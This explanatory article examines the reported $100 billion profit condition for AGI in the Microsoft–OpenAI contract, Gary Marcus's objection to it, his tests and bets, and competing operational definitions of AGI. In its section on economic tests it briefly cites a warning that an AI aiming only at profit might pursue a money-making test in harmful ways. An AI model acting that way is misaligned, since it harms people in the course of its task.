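# Gary Marcus and the reported $100 billion definition of AGI

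## What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability at or above the human level, rather than skill at a single job. People disagree about what else the term covers, and for several years that disagreement had large financial stakes. Microsoft had a contract to use the technology of the AI company OpenAI, and its rights were to change once OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the definition absurd. According to later reporting, the companies had kept a definition based on ability and added the profit figure to it.

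OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk among its founders and donors, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in a court filing against him. Its articles of incorporation, an exhibit listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is partly economic, since it counts work that people pay for and ignores other abilities, but it compares AI with human workers and does not depend on how much anyone earns. It also includes no test, and it leaves open which jobs count, how many of them make up "most", and who decides.

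When OpenAI announced its deal with Microsoft in July 2019, it also described an AGI as a system that could master a subject as well as the world's leading experts, and master more subjects than any one person. Fortune (2019) described AGI as computers that learn new skills and carry out varied tasks as humans do. These descriptions are adequate for a mission statement but too loose for a contract, because somebody has to be able to name the day on which the rights change.

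### Why the 2019 contract needed the term

OpenAI wanted far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return, according to court records reviewed by GeekWire, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial license to its technology.

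*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's public wording over the years, starting with its July 2019 statement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI later wrote on its website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as quoted in a court filing republished by HackerNoon (2024).

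A nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit everyone can sell what it builds along the way, but licensing AGI itself to one company would mean handing over what it was founded to look after. So Microsoft had paid for pre-AGI technology, but not for AGI. OpenAI had given investors a similar warning in its August 2018 term sheet for the planned for-profit, which The Verge also lists among the exhibits. There, OpenAI advised them to treat their money as a donation, since nobody could be sure what money would be for in "a post-AGI world".

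The 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short note by Hayden Field for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system" that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work". This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, with "system" in the singular. The passage Field quoted contains no dollar figure.

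The charter's words were no more precise in the contract, and OpenAI had the power to apply them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes OpenAI's board as having sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. GeekWire found that Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. But if TechRepublic is right, Microsoft could not veto the declaration that would cut off its license. Its exposure grew as it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

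### The December 2024 report and its headlines

The Information reported on a newer agreement, which the companies had made in 2023 and not disclosed. According to the central passage, which Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the largest total return that its first backers, Microsoft among them, could claim from its profits. The Information attributed this to documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, which gave the total as about $100 billion.

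The phrases "only when" and "ability to generate" matter more than the number. "Only when" makes such systems a requirement for AGI, but it does not imply that any system with that earning power is AGI. "Ability to generate" refers to what the systems could earn, not what they have already earned.

Some outlets understood the report to mean that the agreement also kept the charter definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described an agreement under which AGI outperforms humans at most commercially valuable work, "with one key addition", the returns of around $100 billion. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* (2024), a summary on a technology discussion site, also mentioned "most economically valuable work", though its headline gave only the profit criterion.

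Shorter accounts differed more from the original. Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, wrote that the companies would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This keeps the word "can" but leaves the comparison with human workers out of the companies' definition. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* also dropped "can", saying that a model would count as AGI as soon as it broke the $100 billion mark. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* said the companies defined AGI as OpenAI itself earning at least that sum. It assumed the figure was annual, though The Information had reported a total, and acknowledged that it was written without access to the original article. TechRepublic later described the trigger as a declaration of AGI "or"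 a profitability threshold, which would make either one enough.

OpenAI was far from making $100 billion in profit. The Decoder noted that the company was losing money in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Mira Murati, who was a senior OpenAI executive two years before the report, testified that the goal people mentioned most often inside the company at that time was $100 million in revenue, according to GeekWire. That is a thousandth of the $100 billion figure, and it does not subtract costs.

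### Two declarations

The journalist Steven Levy gave a fuller account of the contract in a July 2025 column for WIRED. According to Levy, OpenAI had to make two declarations before Microsoft lost its access.

OpenAI's board would first declare that a system met the charter definition of AGI, which concerns ability and not money. Under a condition added in 2023, the board would then have to declare "sufficient AGI", meaning a system able to generate the profits owed to OpenAI's investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI needed evidence that the system would generate this money, but did not need to have earned it already. Microsoft had to accept the second declaration unless it had reasonable grounds to dispute it, so it could contest a weak forecast but could not keep its license just by refusing to agree. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had, but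 would have lost access to whatever OpenAI developed afterwards.

Levy reported that the contract barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban, on building AGI with OpenAI's research. Under the narrower ban, Microsoft could have started over with its own research in case it lost access to OpenAI's, instead of having to wait for OpenAI to build AGI.

Levy's account helps explain why Microsoft would want the 2023 addition. Under the charter definition alone, a board on which Microsoft had no seat could end the license based on its own reading of a loose phrase. Sufficient AGI added a number that Microsoft could check and dispute. The two companies could still have disagreed, because evidence of profits that a new system will earn over many years is a forecast, and they had opposite interests in how to interpret it. The companies amended these terms in October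 2025 and again, as Microsoft (2026) announced, in April 2026.

Reports conflict on how much Microsoft would lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025), Microsoft's access to AGI would become void once OpenAI achieved it. Microsoft wanted that clause removed, but OpenAI had so far refused. An unnamed source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, according to The Decoder. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

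Some of this may be less contradictory than it looks. A system that met the charter definition but fell short of sufficient AGI would be AGI, and Microsoft would still be able to use it. Molo could have been describing the period between those two thresholds. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the 2030 date.

### Where the $100 billion came from

The profit cap was the maximum total return that an early investor could receive from OpenAI under its former structure. Profits would go to investors until they reached that maximum, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

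The Information's wording ties the 2023 condition to this cap, since the sum is the most that the earliest investors could claim. The figure therefore looks like a repayment condition. It reflects what OpenAI owed those investors, and it would have been different if they had invested more or accepted a lower return. If they had accepted half the return, the threshold for sufficient AGI would presumably have been about $50 billion, even though the system would have been equally intelligent.

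Willison quotes a fantasy that the finance columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, and its board cuts the investors a check for their capped return and says "bye". Without a profit condition, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's license while the investors, unlike Levine's, were still far short of their maximum return. The condition required OpenAI to show that it had a system capable of generating that return. This protected the investors only partly, because OpenAI could meet the condition before the system had earned the money.

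On May 11, 2026, the day Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella testified, the court also heard that Microsoft had been aiming for a $92 billion return on its early investments. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traces that goal to planning documents from early 2023. Luciano-Adams reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set out a "target redemption amount", the overall return the company expected on its $13 billion. The $92 billion target was about seven times that investment, and it was to rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 percent a year until OpenAI had paid it. At 20 percent a year, a sum doubles in just under four years. David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone their target, including about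 $6 billion for the nonprofit.

The $92 billion may have made up most of the $100 billion, but neither Bloomberg Law nor Luciano-Adams connects the two figures. Both date from 2023 and concern what investors were to get back, and The Information counted Microsoft among the earliest investors. If Schizer's total is right, however, OpenAI owed well over $100 billion in all, so the $100 billion must have covered only some investors, and no published account lists which ones.

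The yearly increases in the amount owed to early investors make it even harder to equate that amount with sufficient AGI. If the threshold for sufficient AGI was whatever they were owed at the time, it would have risen every year from 2025, whereas a fixed threshold would soon have fallen below the amount owed.

### What is on paper

The 2019 contract is a court exhibit, so its use of the charter definition is publicly documented. The 2023 terms are less well documented. Their text does not appear in the trial coverage, and no outlet is known to have published it. The $100 billion figure and the phrase about the "ability to generate" profits come from The Information's account of investor documents. Those documents are good evidence of what OpenAI told its investors, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the contract provides. The 2030 date comes from a single anonymous source. The public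 has only Levy's description of the two declarations, the limits on Microsoft's right to object, and the broad ban on building AGI, and cannot check it against the contract.

Levy's account still deserves more weight than the headlines. It matches the 2019 contract on the charter definition and The Information's reporting on the ability to earn, and it gives the profit figure a purpose that makes sense.

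### Two invented cases

Suppose OpenAI builds a program that only designs obesity drugs, and the drugs bring it $120 billion in profit. The program would be AGI by the headline version but nowhere near it by the charter definition, because it does one kind of work. Under the terms Levy described, the board could not honestly make its declaration about ability, the question of sufficient AGI would not arise, and Microsoft would keep its license to a lucrative product. The profits alone would end Microsoft's access to later models only if TechRepublic's "or" is correct. That would have been a poor bargain for Microsoft, which, as Hood had noted in 2019, expected its main gains to come from cloud revenue rather than the capped return.

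Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people do, and puts it online for anyone to copy and run for free. It would count as AGI under the charter definition, where price is irrelevant. Under the headline version it could never be AGI, because it earns nothing. Under Levy's terms the board could declare AGI straight away, but it is unclear whether a system has the "ability to generate" $100 billion if its owner has chosen not to charge for it. Arguably it does, since the same system could plausibly have earned that much if sold by subscription. But OpenAI would need evidence that the profits were coming, and it would struggle to produce any while people could run the system for free. Microsoft would have reasonable grounds to object, and its license would continue.

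OpenAI's board would then have formally declared a system to be AGI, but the system would still not be sufficient AGI. The two accounts differ on whether the profit figure is part of the definition of AGI. The Information reported that AGI would be achieved only when a system could earn that much profit. In Levy's account, the board first decides whether the system is AGI, and the profit figure then determines when Microsoft's rights end.

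## Marcus's objection to a profit definition

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known skeptics of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He also founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

Marcus made his objection in a short essay, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. The essay looks ahead to the rest of 2025 and mentions what was then the latest blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so Marcus apparently published it that January. Only a few lines are about the profit definition. His wider complaint is that AGI has long had a "reasonably clear" meaning, and that people keep replacing it with something vaguer or easier to reach.

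### Four ways to redefine AGI

Two of the four moves Marcus describes are economic. The charter defines AGI by the work systems can do. Marcus also recalled, though he wasn't certain, that OpenAI had once suggested a figure of 80 percent of economically valuable human work. He agreed that such a milestone would matter economically and socially, but objected that it leaves out the flexibility and resourcefulness that researchers had meant by AGI.

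Marcus thought the profit definition, his other economic example, was worse because it leaves out cognition altogether. He wrote, "By that absurd definition, Apple iPhones achieved AGI long ago."

Marcus also accused some people of declaring success too early by redefining AGI as whatever AI already does. His example was a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that the models of the time could not reliably write a biography without making things up. Agüera y Arcas has not changed his position. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas considers generality and level of intelligence separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This argument concerns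 abilities rather than money, so Marcus's list mixes a scientific dispute with commercial ones.

Finally, he criticized people who write whole essays about the consequences of AGI without defining it, and he counted Altman among them.

Marcus got some details of the OpenAI story wrong. He wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI "are considering" a profit definition, whereas The Information had described an agreement the companies made in 2023. His version was milder, since a definition under consideration doesn't bind anyone. But he also wrote that OpenAI had apparently shifted toward defining AGI "purely in terms of profits", which goes further than the reported wording. He treated a phrase OpenAI used in February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", as the sound original and said the mission creep came afterwards. This chronology is wrong, because OpenAI's charter had already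 defined AGI by economic work in 2018, almost five years earlier.

Around New Year 2025, Marcus also published 25 predictions for the coming year. He was highly confident that AGI would not arrive and that people would keep weakening the definition "or even try to define it in financial rather than scientific terms". The last part was a safe prediction, since The Information had reported a financial definition only days before.

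In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang an unusual test of whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. That test uses a financial measure, but an iPhone would fail it because the AI has to build the company itself.

### His own definition and tests

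Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. In the 2025 essay, he says he came up with this definition in May 2023 after talking to Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, and that both approved it. He adds that Peter Voss, who probably coined the term independently, also accepted it.

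The year looks like a mistake, because the same definition appears in Marcus's open letter of May 31, 2022, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. In the letter, he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. An update to the letter confirms that Legg was happy with the definition.

Despite his earlier approval, Legg described AGI in 2023 as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can do. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that lowered the bar. He pointed out that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better than the average person at arithmetic. Legg complained that some people now set the bar so high that most humans would not pass. Both men still defined AGI by cognitive ability, but they disagreed on how much of it AGI requires.

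The letter to Musk also shows that Marcus did not think the definition was enough to settle a bet. He called the term "pretty vague" and said that the two of them ought to "operationalize" it, meaning to say in practical terms what would count. With Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, he proposed five tests. An AI would have to do the following:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
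- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win the bet if AI passed at least three of the tests. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other supporters brought it to half a million dollars. It also reports that Goertzel thought passing the tests would signify real progress. Musk had not replied when the article was published.

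Marcus did manage to make a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. They set out the terms on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

The two men expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks: follow a new movie, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours. Writing persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases and writing the bug-free code from the earlier list require expert skill. The other four tasks are at the limit of what people can do. These are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber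 scientific discoveries and translating proofs. The two men left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

A panel of judges will decide the bet based on what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage told the judges not to mark a task as failed merely because nobody had built a system for it, for instance because it "lacks commercial potential". The bet therefore separates ability from earning power, a distinction Marcus accused the profit definition of ignoring.

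To complete eight of the ten tasks, an AI has to manage at least two of the hardest four. Under the terms Marcus offered Musk, the movie, novel and kitchen tasks would have been enough, and ordinary people can do all three. In the 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that other people's goalposts had moved and his had not. His definition did not change, but his tests became considerably harder.

Marcus has a fair defense. The two men drew their tasks partly from a list meant to capture the abilities of leading humans, and they agreed only that eight out of ten would be "strong evidence" of generality. Such evidence can be harder to produce than generality itself, but that means a system could satisfy his definition and still fail the bet. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Marcus still cited the ten tasks in September 2026, in response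 to Huang's claim that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The argument step by step

Marcus did not set out his case against the profit definition formally, but it amounts to this:

1. AGI is the name of a cognitive property, a flexible and general kind of ability.
2. Something can make a lot of money without having that property.
3. So a profit test does not define AGI.
4. So a company that uses one has changed the subject.

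History mostly supports the claim that AGI refers to a cognitive property. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) traces the idea to work such as a 2007 paper in which Legg and a co-author characterized intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. But *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, quotes an early definition that requires systems to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Usefulness at work was therefore part of the idea early on, which weakens Marcus's complaint that the charter definition departed from what people in the field had meant. This doesn't support defining AGI by profit, because a system can be usable in a factory regardless of how much money it makes.

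The phrase "reasonably clear" is harder to defend. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Goertzel, who approved a definition that measures AGI against human intelligence, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Marcus also leaves unclear whether he defines AGI by its abilities or by the process that produces them. His 2022 definition mentions only abilities, but the 2026 essay warns against treating behavior as decisive. Its example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they had never seen, without any sign of flexible reasoning. By that standard, even completing eight tasks out of ten might not be enough. These problems don't justify a profit test, since profits are even weaker evidence of the underlying process than behavior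 is.

A product can make money without having general ability. The iPhone does, and an AI that only designs drugs could too. Profit also depends on factors outside the AI system. If a competitor released an equally good model at half the price, OpenAI's expected profits would fall, even though its own model would be as capable as before.

If both premises are right, profit cannot define AGI, but Marcus's argument does not rule out profit as evidence of AGI.

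The weakest step in Marcus's argument is the "changed the subject" claim, because it depends on what the companies agreed. In Levy's account, a system had to meet the charter definition before the profit condition mattered. An iPhone does not meet it, because it isn't highly autonomous and doesn't outperform people at most paid work. The iPhone example is a good reply to the headlines, but it does not work against the contract as Levy described it. Marcus could answer that the charter definition is also economic, so the contract still didn't refer directly to cognition. He would have a point about the wording, but an iPhone would still not meet the definition.

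The iPhone is also the wrong kind of counterexample for what The Information reported. It shows that large profits are not sufficient for AGI, but the reported "only when" made earning power a necessary condition. To show that this is a bad definition, Marcus would need an example of a system as flexible as a human mind that could not make $100 billion, perhaps because its owner gives it away. His objection works well in this form, and it holds even if the contract kept the charter definition.

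Giving a word a special meaning inside a contract is also different from telling the public that this is what the word means. The charge of changing the subject would be much stronger if OpenAI had announced AGI on the basis of its profits, and it is not known to have done so. Marcus did see why the contract mattered. When a host asked him why the semantics were important, he pointed to what Microsoft stood to lose under its agreement with OpenAI, according to TWiT's *Debating AI's Future*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of a March 2025 interview.

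### Whether the term has scientific content

Marcus does not appear to have claimed that AGI is a commercial term with no scientific content, though people often credit him with saying so. The closest he comes in his own writing is telling Musk that the term is "pretty vague", and he immediately followed that remark with a definition. A reader, not Marcus, commented under the 2025 essay that AGI was turning from a technical milestone into a "branding tool".

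Other critics question the concept of AGI itself. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI "a vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, also calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, although he exempts the statistical measure that psychologists derive from IQ tests.

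The Microsoft contract cannot establish any of this, because it shows only how two companies used the term AGI when dividing up rights and money. If an insurance policy defined a drought as a 40 percent fall in a farm's income, meteorologists would still know what a drought is. Gopnik's argument does not depend on the contract. She reasons that different problems call for different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict, as when young children learn quickly but plan badly.

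Marcus accepts part of her reasoning. In the letter to Musk, he quoted two psychologists who say that "the mind is not one thing". He concluded that AGI would be very hard to build and would need many tools, but not that the idea was empty.

The stronger claim would also undermine his own case, because he can only accuse companies of redefining AGI if the term already had a meaning. He has also kept treating AGI as a real goal. On the podcast Keen On America, he said that "of course we are getting to AGI eventually" and predicted that it would happen by 2100. In December 2025, he argued that AGI could deliver the revolution that language models probably never will, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which turns a cognitive definition into a score.

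### One job at a time

Marcus's objection to the charter definition does not depend on the profit figure. He asks us to imagine that companies build a separate specialized system for every job, such as one for doing tax returns and another for reading X-rays, until machines outperform people at most paid work. This would transform the economy, but no single system would be general. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so such a collection arguably meets its definition of AGI.

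The 2019 contract is less open to this objection, perhaps by accident, because it refers to a "highly autonomous system" in the singular. Marcus had to add the same requirement to his own bet. In June 2024 he added to the letter to Musk that a single system had to pass the three tests, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

The singular "system" does not completely exclude a collection of narrow programs, since a company could put a thousand of them behind one chat window and call the result a system. The bet with Brundage addresses this by ruling out ten completely separate systems, allowing some tailoring to each task, and letting the judges decide how general a winning system is. The 2019 contract left that judgment to OpenAI's board.

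## The case for operational definitions of AGI

When Marcus told Musk that they should "operationalize" AGI, he borrowed an idea from physics. An operational definition specifies the test or measurement that decides whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in a 1927 book. He had earlier created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, and he had to devise new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he wrote that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length of a table is what people get when they lay a ruler along it.

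Philosophers came to reject this as a theory of meaning, and Bridgman later conceded that the sentence went too far when taken out of context. If a concept is nothing more than its test, nobody can ask whether the test is any good. Psychologists kept using operational definitions without the theory. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding, but he did not think hunger was just a number of hours. A sick rat may refuse food after a day without eating, and Tolman's measure would wrongly count it as hungry. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

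A stipulative definition is a meaning that people assign to a word for a stated purpose. If a landlord and a tenant agree that "winter" begins on the first day the town hall thermometer reads below 5°C, their definition is stipulative. It is also operational, because anyone can read the thermometer. But it doesn't explain what temperature is. A scientific account does that by describing the motion of molecules.

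The $100 billion condition resembles the lease. It fails as an account of intelligence, which is how Marcus judged it, but it can be defended as something more modest. Nobody is known to have defended it in a direct reply to Marcus. Levy and the other defenders discussed here argue in general terms. *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, discusses Marcus by name, but it addresses his own tests and came out a year before the profit figure became public.

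### A trigger that a court can apply

If Microsoft and OpenAI had disputed whether AGI had arrived, a judge might have had to decide. A judge can read sales forecasts and hear from accountants, but has no established way of telling whether a machine is "flexible and general". The parties to a contract can also give a word whatever meaning suits them without making any claim about minds. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) scores rival definitions of AGI but leaves out contractual triggers, because they set a threshold by fiat and aren't meant to describe or measure anything.

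This defense works only while the special meaning is used only within the contract. Someone who hears that OpenAI has declared AGI will not think of a repayment schedule. The companies could have avoided the confusion by calling the condition "the repayment threshold". In Levy's account, they went some way toward this by using a separate label, "sufficient AGI". Using a separate name fits Bridgman's view that, strictly speaking, different measuring operations need different names, and that they may share a name only where their results agree.

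Some evidence suggests that the special meaning was confined to the contract. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper describing GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, takes this as a sign that Microsoft ignored its financial definition when doing so helped its marketing. But the paper is also what one would expect if the profit figure was only ever a contract term and the researchers were using "AGI" in its ordinary sense.

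### A test that a system can fail

Levy made a more practical case in his WIRED column, arguing that the clause required a benchmark the companies could use. The charter had not supplied one. Aguilera Briones writes, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed," and rates the charter's definition "partial" on all five criteria: whether people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, how clear it is about autonomy, whom it compares machines with, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. Lawyers could argue for years about what the charter leaves unspecified, such as how good the work must be and how much supervision and expense are acceptable.

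But a test can be easy to apply and still be worthless. Counting the letters in a system's name, for example, is easy but has nothing to do with the system's ability. Profit is a better test, since more capable systems can presumably earn more, but its defenders have to show how closely it tracks ability, not just that it is clear.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had options besides a profit figure and a vague phrase. Marcus and Brundage wrote ten tasks that a system can clearly fail, and appointed judges. The companies could have done something similar with a longer list and a larger budget. That would have tested ability, though it would have been slower and more open to dispute than a dollar figure.

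### What investors and governments want to know

Investors want to know whether they will get their money back, and governments want to know what will happen to jobs. Neither needs a theory of intelligence for that. Aguilera Briones grants that this is the best argument for economic definitions in general: AGI, whatever it is, matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on replacing labor measures what society cares about.

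Aguilera Briones also gives the main objection, which is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A company may replace a worker with a machine that is worse at the job but far cheaper. A machine may also match people at tasks nobody pays for.

Marcus's views support keeping AGI separate from economic value. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society in London, he said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now", according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*. His favorite AI system was AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. If such a specialized system can be so valuable, people who care about value should measure it without needing to call it AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, offers a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply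 than people.

Governments may also want a warning before a dangerous system is in wide use. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger protective action early can reasonably allow false alarms, while one meant to give a final verdict cannot. Actual profits are a poor early warning because a company earns them only after it starts selling the system.

### The same system at two prices

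The profit from an AI system can change even when its abilities don't. Suppose a system has 200 million users and its owner makes a profit of $10 a month on each of them. That comes to $24 billion a year, so the system would reach $100 billion in just over four years. If a competitor released an equally good system and the price war cut the profit to $1 a month per user, the same system would make $2.4 billion a year and take about 42 years to reach $100 billion.

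The measure has fallen by nine-tenths although the system's ability has not changed, so profit has poor construct validity as a test of intelligence. It is also a poor measure of economic effect, because it counts only the part of the benefit that the owner keeps. The 200 million users are getting the same work done for less money, so the benefit to everyone else has grown while the owner's profit has shrunk.

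For repayment, however, profit is the right thing to measure. Investors who must wait 42 years are much worse off than investors who must wait four, and a condition meant to protect them should reflect that.

The example also exposes a gap in the reported wording, which required the "ability to generate" a total but, as far as published reports show, set no deadline. Without a deadline, both versions of the system would qualify, as would almost any product that stays profitable for long enough. With a ten-year deadline, only the first version would qualify, but someone would have to choose that deadline for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

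### Other economic tests

Several proposed economic tests do not depend on one company's profits. *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. The test is whether machines can do the jobs people do for a living. MIRI considered it more demanding than Goertzel's test, which requires a robot to enroll at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson's test measures ability much more directly than a profit test does, since a price war would not affect the result. But Marcus's objection to the charter also applies to Nilsson's test, because a thousand specialized programs might pass it together.

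Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million over several months. He offered this as a test of what he called "artificial capable intelligence", not of AGI. *Position* credits the test with requiring a complex, multi-step task, but warns that an AI aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways. An AI could also pass by luck. If it staked all $100,000 on one fair bet that paid $1 million, it would have a one in ten chance of winning, and if ten copies each made a separate bet of this kind, the chance that at least one won would be about 65 percent. The test would need many runs to distinguish skill from luck.

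Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, preferred a broader measure. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that it was meaningless for companies to claim AGI milestones for themselves, and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent a year. Unlike profit, growth includes gains that go to customers and competitors. But measuring growth doesn't establish which system caused it or whether that system was general, and growth could stay low for years because of regulation or a shortage of electricity.

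In March 2026, Fridman asked Huang whether AI would pass the billion-dollar-company test within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, according to Kahn. He qualified this by adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." According to Buntz, Huang had in mind an agent that creates a briefly popular app. Huang also said that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

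Huang was claiming that AI could pass his own looser version of a test Fridman had made up. Neither Kahn nor Buntz reports that any AI had built such a company. A company's value also depends on what investors expect, so an unchanged app could pass during a bubble and fail a month later. The claim shows that an economic test can leave much open to interpretation even when it contains an exact number.

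### Google DeepMind's levels

Cognitive definitions can be operational too. *Position*, which Shane Legg co-wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, sorts AI systems by performance and by generality. Performance means how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing competes only with that of people who are fluent in English. The levels above ordinary software are:

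- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system is either narrow or general. A general system must reach its performance level on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but not physical work. AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. *Position* suggests that "Competent AGI" is closest to what many people had meant by "AGI", and that the OpenAI charter sets a higher bar, closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

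One of the paper's six principles is that a system should count as AGI if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has released it, because laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. The contract's reported wording partly follows this principle, since OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. But the wording referred to potential profit, which depends on the market as well as the system.

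The levels fall short of a full operational definition because they have no test. *Position* does not choose the tasks, and it declines to set the share of them, such as 90 percent, that a system must pass. It praises Marcus for attaching tests to his definition but says passing them might not be enough for AGI.

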